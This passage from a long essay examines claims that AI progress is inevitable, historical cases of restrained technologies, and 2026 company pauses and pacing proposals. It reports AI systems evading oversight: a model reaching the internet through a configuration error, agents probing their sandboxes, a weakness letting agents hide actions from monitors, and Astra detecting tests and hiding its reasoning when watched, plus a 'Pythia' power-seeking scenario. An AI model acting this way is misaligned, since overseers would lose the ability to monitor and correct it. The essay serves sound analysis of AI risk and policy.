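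O'Neill and colleagues blame the pursuit of endless growth. They want AI developers to replace optimisation (getting as much of something as possible) with *satisficing* (getting enough and then stopping). They also propose limits on total resource use because, they argue, greater efficiency otherwise leads people to produce and consume more instead of saving what they have gained. They would treat AI as a common resource, and they favour AI tools that help people over AI agents that act alone.

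A fixed limit on total resource use would help prevent the outcome Critch imagined, since firms could not use up the last of the water. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that states also compete for security, because no authority above them will come to their aid. Two countries that had given up growth could still fear each other's armies and race to automate their own. And a country that adopted satisficing alone would be one of the walled gardens that Alexander thought would fall.

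### Pythia as a warning

In an online forum essay, the pseudonymous writer plex accepts much of Land's forecast and treats it as a description of how everyone could die. In the essay, Pythia is a system that has lost every value except the desire for more power.

The essay adopts the weak reading of Land's invasion from the future, in which the future affects the present only through predictions of it. It adds that better predictors can act on a more distant future. Unlike lumpenspace, who expected competition to favour machines that value intelligence, plex expects it to leave only the desire for power. This could happen even inside a singleton, if parts of it began to compete.

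Unlike Land, plex thinks that people can probably avoid this outcome. The essay borrows a distinction from physics between stable and *metastable* states. Diamond, for example, is metastable at room temperature. Graphite is a more stable form of carbon, but diamond turns into it too slowly to matter on a human timescale. A superintelligence with good values might last in the same way by checking itself for changes and restoring an earlier copy if it found any.

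Whether that could work for very long periods depends on whether the checks keep improving. If such a system had a 1 per cent chance of losing its values in every century, it would have less than a 1 per cent chance of still having them after 500 centuries. If it started with the same risk but halved it each century, the total risk would never exceed 2 per cent. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Some researchers have argued that nobody can fully verify or control arbitrarily powerful systems. plex answers that these results mostly concern programs in general, and that engineers might choose one that is unusually easy to understand.

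plex thinks that today's methods, such as training models with rewards and using AI systems to watch one another, are far too weak, and asks for a solution that works once and for all. That demand follows if every flaw in a machine's values grows until Pythia takes over. But the essay argues for this mainly from the usefulness of power, and a useful means does not always become an end. If small flaws often stay small or people can correct them, then imperfect methods are worth more than plex allows. The proposed escape also leads back to a single supreme machine and the danger that Bostrom saw in it.

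### Loyal machines and human decisions

Critch's shortest story shows most clearly why loyal AI systems may not be enough to prevent catastrophe. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks, and each promises to destroy the other if its system detects one. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, officials monitor the systems under public orders to retaliate if an attack is reported. In both versions, a system malfunctions and everyone dies. Better engineering would make a malfunction less likely, but it would not remove the two threats, which were also necessary for the war. Having officials involved made no difference, because their orders left them no choice.

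Hendrycks and colleagues similarly distinguish problems with a clear test of success, such as getting today's AI models to follow instructions, from problems that change as people work on them, such as steering a whole population of rapidly changing AI systems. A company that has got its own model to follow instructions may have done little to help steer that population.

But people made the decisions in each of these stories. In the war story, governments chose automatic retaliation or ordered their officials to behave like machines. Directors cancelled the meetings with their chief executive. If a writer reports only that competitive pressure removed people from control, readers may conclude that nobody could have decided differently. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom O'Neill and colleagues quote, predicted that rich people would use AI to replace workers and added, "That's not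 AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". Blaming the system explains why many employers would do this, but each employer would still have chosen to replace workers.

Executives can use the process view as an excuse, saying that if they held back, somebody else would go ahead. The fish farms show what is wrong with this excuse. Whatever the other owners do, Steve gains 299 dollars a month by switching off his filter and costs them 999 dollars in total, even though he could truthfully say that the lake's fate does not depend on him. He would also be less to blame for running his farm without a filter if he campaigned for a fine on everyone who did so, himself included, than if he paid a lobbyist to prevent one.

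## Whether AI development can be slowed or steered

An executive who says that somebody else would build AI anyway is making the factual claim that it will arrive at about the same time and in about the same form whatever anyone does. If that is true, a pause costs money and achieves nothing. Many people who have never read Land believe something like this, and some have offered historical evidence for it.

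### Ellul, Winner and Kelly

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made an early version of the claim in *La Technique* (1954), later translated as *The Technological Society*. By "technique" he meant any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient, in offices and armies as much as in factories. He thought that once people compare methods only by measured results, they no longer really choose between them. If one of two operations for an illness kills half as many patients as the other, a hospital has hardly any choice about which to use. Each technique also causes problems that call for further techniques, so technique as a whole grows without anyone directing it. But in a foreword to the American edition of 1964, Ellul explained that he was describing what would happen if people gave up their responsibilities, and that he hoped they would not.

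In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described *reverse adaptation*, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. For example, a school that buys software for marking multiple-choice tests may start teaching what those tests can measure. This resembles Land's idea that means become ends, but the change in this example comes from ordinary decisions that the teachers could notice and reverse.

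Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, took a more cheerful view in *What Technology Wants* (2010), where he treated all technology as one system with tendencies of its own. He thought that inventions such as the electric light were bound to appear once their ingredients existed, but that people could still choose many of the details.

### Mechanize's argument

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. The unconditional accelerationists had reached a similar conclusion from philosophy and cybernetics, whereas Barnett and colleagues rely mainly on history.

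Their first kind of evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to extract aluminium using an electric current. A German and a British engineer ran the first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that several people independently making the same discovery was normal in science, and that discoveries made only once needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

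Their second kind of evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs' ancestors had been separated from his for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

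They apply this to AI, arguing that a machine could in principle do any task and that machines that replace people should eventually outcompete machines that help them. For example, a vacuum cleaner still needs somebody in the room, but a thousand factory-made robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Firms and countries that refused to automate would fall behind. Barnett and colleagues welcome this because they expect automation to bring great wealth and longer lives, and they end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

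The words "in principle" and "eventually" allow for long delays. Lille opened a driverless metro line in 1983, but most metro lines in the world still have drivers, partly because converting old lines is expensive and unions resist it. Driverless trains may eventually take over, but someone who became a metro driver in Paris in 1983 could still have spent a whole career in the job.

### Whether, when and in what form

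Barnett and colleagues treat three claims as one: that somebody will eventually invent a technology, that nobody can change when it arrives, and that its form and uses are settled in advance. Their evidence supports the first much better than the other two.

Simultaneous invention shows that a single inventor rarely matters. If ten teams are working on the same invention and each has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in any year, the first success comes after about 1.5 years on average. If one team gives up, the average rises to about 1.6 years, so that team is right to think that leaving makes little difference. But if a treaty cuts every team's chance to 1 per cent, the average rises to more than ten years. The history of invention is therefore good evidence that no participant can stop the process alone (the weak reading of autonomy), but poor evidence that all of them together could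 not (the strong reading).

The jet engine also shows that the date when a technology arrives can change. Frank Whittle, the British engineer, patented his design in 1930, but the Air Ministry declined to pay for its development, and he did not run an engine until 1937. The timing of ironworking varied even more between societies. The Aztecs had no iron tools in 1519, more than 2,500 years after people in the Near East began making them.

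Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They also say that the real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it. If their engineers can hasten it, the date is not fixed. The timing matters for AI risk because people who fear losing control of AI mostly want time to learn how to keep control, and ten more years might be enough even if superintelligence were certain to come.

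The form and use of technologies vary more than the essay suggests. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Barnett and colleagues, Drago notes that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Historians often attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts, but Drago rejects that explanation because people could have pushed wheelbarrows. Either way, knowing about the wheel did not lead people to use it for transport. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives a more recent example. Household refrigerators could have burned gas, but they run on electric motors because of the influence power companies had over customers decades ago.

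Barnett and colleagues also mention that vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved eyes like cameras. But in a human eye the nerve fibres lie in front of the cells that detect light, which leaves a blind spot where the fibres go out through the back. An octopus's eye has its fibres behind those cells, so it has no blind spot. In AI, details of this kind could include whether people can inspect a system's reasoning or switch it off. *human agency at stake*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that this is not what limits human agency.

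Drago's most serious charge is that Barnett and colleagues' position is unfalsifiable. They say that restraint fails when a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages, so if restraint succeeds, one can always say that the advantages were not overwhelming enough. The charge is fair as long as nobody measures the advantages separately, but researchers have begun to estimate them before finding out whether restraint worked.

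### Technologies that people held back

The research group AI Impacts has looked for technologies that people had a strong incentive to pursue but did not. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of these cases, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives the dates.

Nuclear power is the best-documented case of a technology being restrained. Opponents stopped a plant at Bodega Bay in California in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants. In the United States, safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Before about 1970, the cost of a new plant had fallen by a steady fraction with each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity. Once companies built fewer plants, engineers learned less about building them cheaply and safely,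 so nuclear power stayed expensive and companies had less reason to build, a positive feedback that strengthened the restraint.

Barnett and colleagues answer that countries could give up nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas. This is a good reply, but for many purposes the AI that people already have can substitute for more advanced AI. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that people could go on using the present models even if companies stopped building more powerful ones tomorrow. A hospital might hardly notice the difference for years, though an army might notice at once if its enemy had the next model.

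Geoengineering is a case with larger potential benefits. AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. A scientist proposed the idea in 1974, but climate scientists and campaigners have prevented even small experiments. Opponents say that nobody has shown it to be safe, but showing that would require experiments. The restraint depended heavily on a taboo among a few researchers. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years.

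Neither case is a perfect test of temptation, as AI Impacts admits. A cooler planet would benefit everybody, so no company could charge for most of the benefits, whereas AI companies expect their customers to pay. It is also far too late for a taboo on AI research, since many thousands of people have built careers on it.

The American government tried and failed to restrict encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the early 1990s, it treated strong encryption software as a weapon and restricted its export. It spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, who had written a free encryption program in 1991, before dropping the case. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would have let officials unscramble messages with a court order. According to Barnett and colleagues, these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread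 over the internet. The government lifted most of the export rules in 2000.

Encryption software was hard to control because anyone could copy it for nothing and run it on an ordinary computer. Training an advanced AI model takes a large data centre full of chips that very few companies can make, which makes AI training more like nuclear power. But a thief can copy a finished model, and people can remember the research ideas behind it and take them elsewhere. Controls are therefore more likely to work before a company trains a model than after the model leaks. Even then, dangerous training would be harder for inspectors to recognise than a half-built reactor, because a data centre training a dangerous AI may look like one updating a search engine.

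Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for anyone who believes in restraint, because countries that forgo them have no substitute. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties, threats and promises of protection did not prevent their invention, but seem to have limited their spread, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Limiting the spread of AI to a similar degree would offer little reassurance if a single system could endanger everyone.

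### How far companies slowed down in 2026

By 2026 some of the people building AI were asking for restraint. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research. They were not yet asking for a slowdown, and they said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September.

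Some companies also stopped work without waiting for their rivals. In August OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. In September a research model got limited internet access through a configuration error, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, and repaired the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that outside evaluators had found further weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired those affecting its main safeguards,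 but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

Anthropic's delay was the longest. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first. The company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

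These decisions refute the claim that competition makes any pause impossible, but they are weaker evidence that companies can slow AI down by much. Amodei wrote that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and all these pauses were shorter than that. A company with a lead can give up some of it for safety, just as a profitable fish farm could run its filter for a while after its neighbours stopped. No company has yet held back long enough to fall clearly behind.

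The pauses also have to offset faster work between them. METR had recently found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a company works at double speed for 46 weeks and stops completely for six, it still makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during its pause, though it was moving more than a hundred employees to safety and related work.

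Sceptics doubt that outsiders can check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. The newsletter accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But new products kept coming out on schedule. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of Amodei's announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise may not show how investors viewed the delay.

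Companies have also released models when they had reasons to wait. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised that it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it. Since 2025 the company's rules have allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them.

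In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks competition can also favour safety. He describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and writes that those companies then became more interested in the same practices. This effect may be real, but a practice that attracts recruits doesn't necessarily prevent disasters. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front for its example to have influence, so it also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner.

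### Proposals that would bind everyone

By the end of 2026, people who wanted a slower pace disagreed mainly about how much slower it should be. Amodei still considered a pause in all AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He asked instead for laws that would require outside testing and independent evaluators inside each company, and that would limit how quickly companies could use AI to build better AI.

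Anthropic has begun to apply a version of this last rule to itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait lengthens each round of the research loop. If each generation of AI took 12 weeks to help build the next (an invented figure), a 14-day wait would make the round 14 weeks and slow the loop by about a seventh. A 90-day wait would make it almost 25 weeks and roughly halve the pace. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could use older models in the meantime. The rule also exempts safety work, and at present Anthropic decides what qualifies.

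On the day Amodei's essay was published, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which society could relax as people became more confident in the safeguards. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company suggested basing these limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is easy to measure, but training in hacking could make a model more dangerous without making it much better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI would also use other tests.

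In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting computing power instead. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, and an independent auditor would check the disclosures. Companies would then have to move chips from research on more capable models to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In one illustration, a company begins with 64 per cent of its computing power in capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster and should be used to negotiate a lasting agreement.

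Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk from AI very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to reach an international agreement. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without letting China win.

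Both Amodei and Lifland therefore think China's response limits what the United States can do alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the common assumption that Chinese companies would carry on and take the lead. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind American companies, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They train on the output of American models, copy methods that others have proved, and sometimes use smuggled chips or stolen secrets.

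If the leader slows down, the follower loses some of the benefit of following. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap between the best models on each side might hardly change. If American companies used less computing power, they would lose part of their lead, though probably not all of it. These are estimates, and a determined Chinese government could respond by spending far more, but they weaken the argument that a country gains nothing by slowing down first.

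Competition law would be a different obstacle to an agreement among American companies. It also made Critch's directors wary of agreements with rivals. By November, lawyers were advising real AI companies on the same problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Governments could write an exception into these laws.

### When belief in inevitability affects the outcome

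If enough people think that nobody can slow AI down, they may stop trying, and then nobody will slow it down. The claim that AI is inevitable would then be an example of hyperstition, a fiction that helps to make itself true. Whether the claim has this effect depends on what the people involved want.

In the fish farm example, Steve's choice doesn't depend on what he believes the other farmers will do. He would switch off his filter even if he were certain that they would keep theirs on, and only something like a fine would change his mind.

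A small loss of confidence in rivals can be enough to keep AI companies racing, even when all of them would prefer a joint pause. Suppose each of five companies values a pause by all five at 10 points, carrying on at 6 points whatever the others do, and pausing while any rival carries on at 0. A company should then pause if it thinks the chance that all four rivals will pause is above 60 per cent. If it gives each rival a 90 per cent chance of pausing, independently of the others, the chance that all four will pause is about 66 per cent, so it pauses. If it gives each rival an 85 per cent chance, the chance that all four will pause is about 52 per cent, so it carries on.

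Judging by their public statements, AI companies look more like the second case. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. If this uncertainty is the real obstacle, audited disclosures like those Larsen and Dean propose might do a lot of good by themselves. But a company that secretly preferred to race while its rivals paused would say the same things in public, and disclosures would restrain it only if they came with penalties.

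Drago thinks Mechanize has a practical reason to promote belief in inevitability. Few people can advance the most capable AI systems, and Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than a billion dollars. Companies that need these researchers benefit if the researchers think that refusing to do the work would change nothing. Drago also finds it inconsistent to recruit for a cause that is bound to win, and compares Mechanize to Marx, who called revolution a law of history but also wrote a pamphlet to start one. This second argument is weaker, because someone who is sure that a cure for a disease will come may still want it ten years sooner.

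Governments can also act on the belief. In *The Stories We Govern By*, a paper presented at the 2025 AI, Ethics, and Society conference, Oldenburg and Papyshev studied *sociotechnical imaginaries*, the shared visions of the future that institutions build into their plans. They compared one text from each of three groups: a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's present harms. They examined the future described in each text, who would win and lose in it, the view of science it reflected, and how much influence people would have. They conclude that such stories can narrow the policies governments consider. For example, people who expect an apocalypse favour central control, while Andreessen treats regulation as the enemy.

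Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite earlier research on policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable, which the researchers thought could create a lock-in. For example, a government that spends 10 billion dollars on data centres because it believes AI is coming anyway has a reason to oppose any rule that would leave them idle. But the researchers also found that the four governments made different plans based on this shared belief, so the belief did not determine what form AI would take.

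Oldenburg and Papyshev say that each group treats the future of AI as predetermined, but the three texts they study fit this thesis unevenly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects a disaster unless people act, and it calls for an international halt and an "off switch", which would be pointless if nothing could stop AI. The Distributed AI Research Institute says that people may refuse harmful systems altogether. Three texts also cannot show how much stories influence governments.

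Bareis and colleagues give examples of warnings that reached politicians. In 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about the risk of extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament. A Californian bill, which the Center for AI Safety helped to draft, would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. The warnings helped the bill reach the governor, but he vetoed it in 2024 after objections from the industry it would have regulated.
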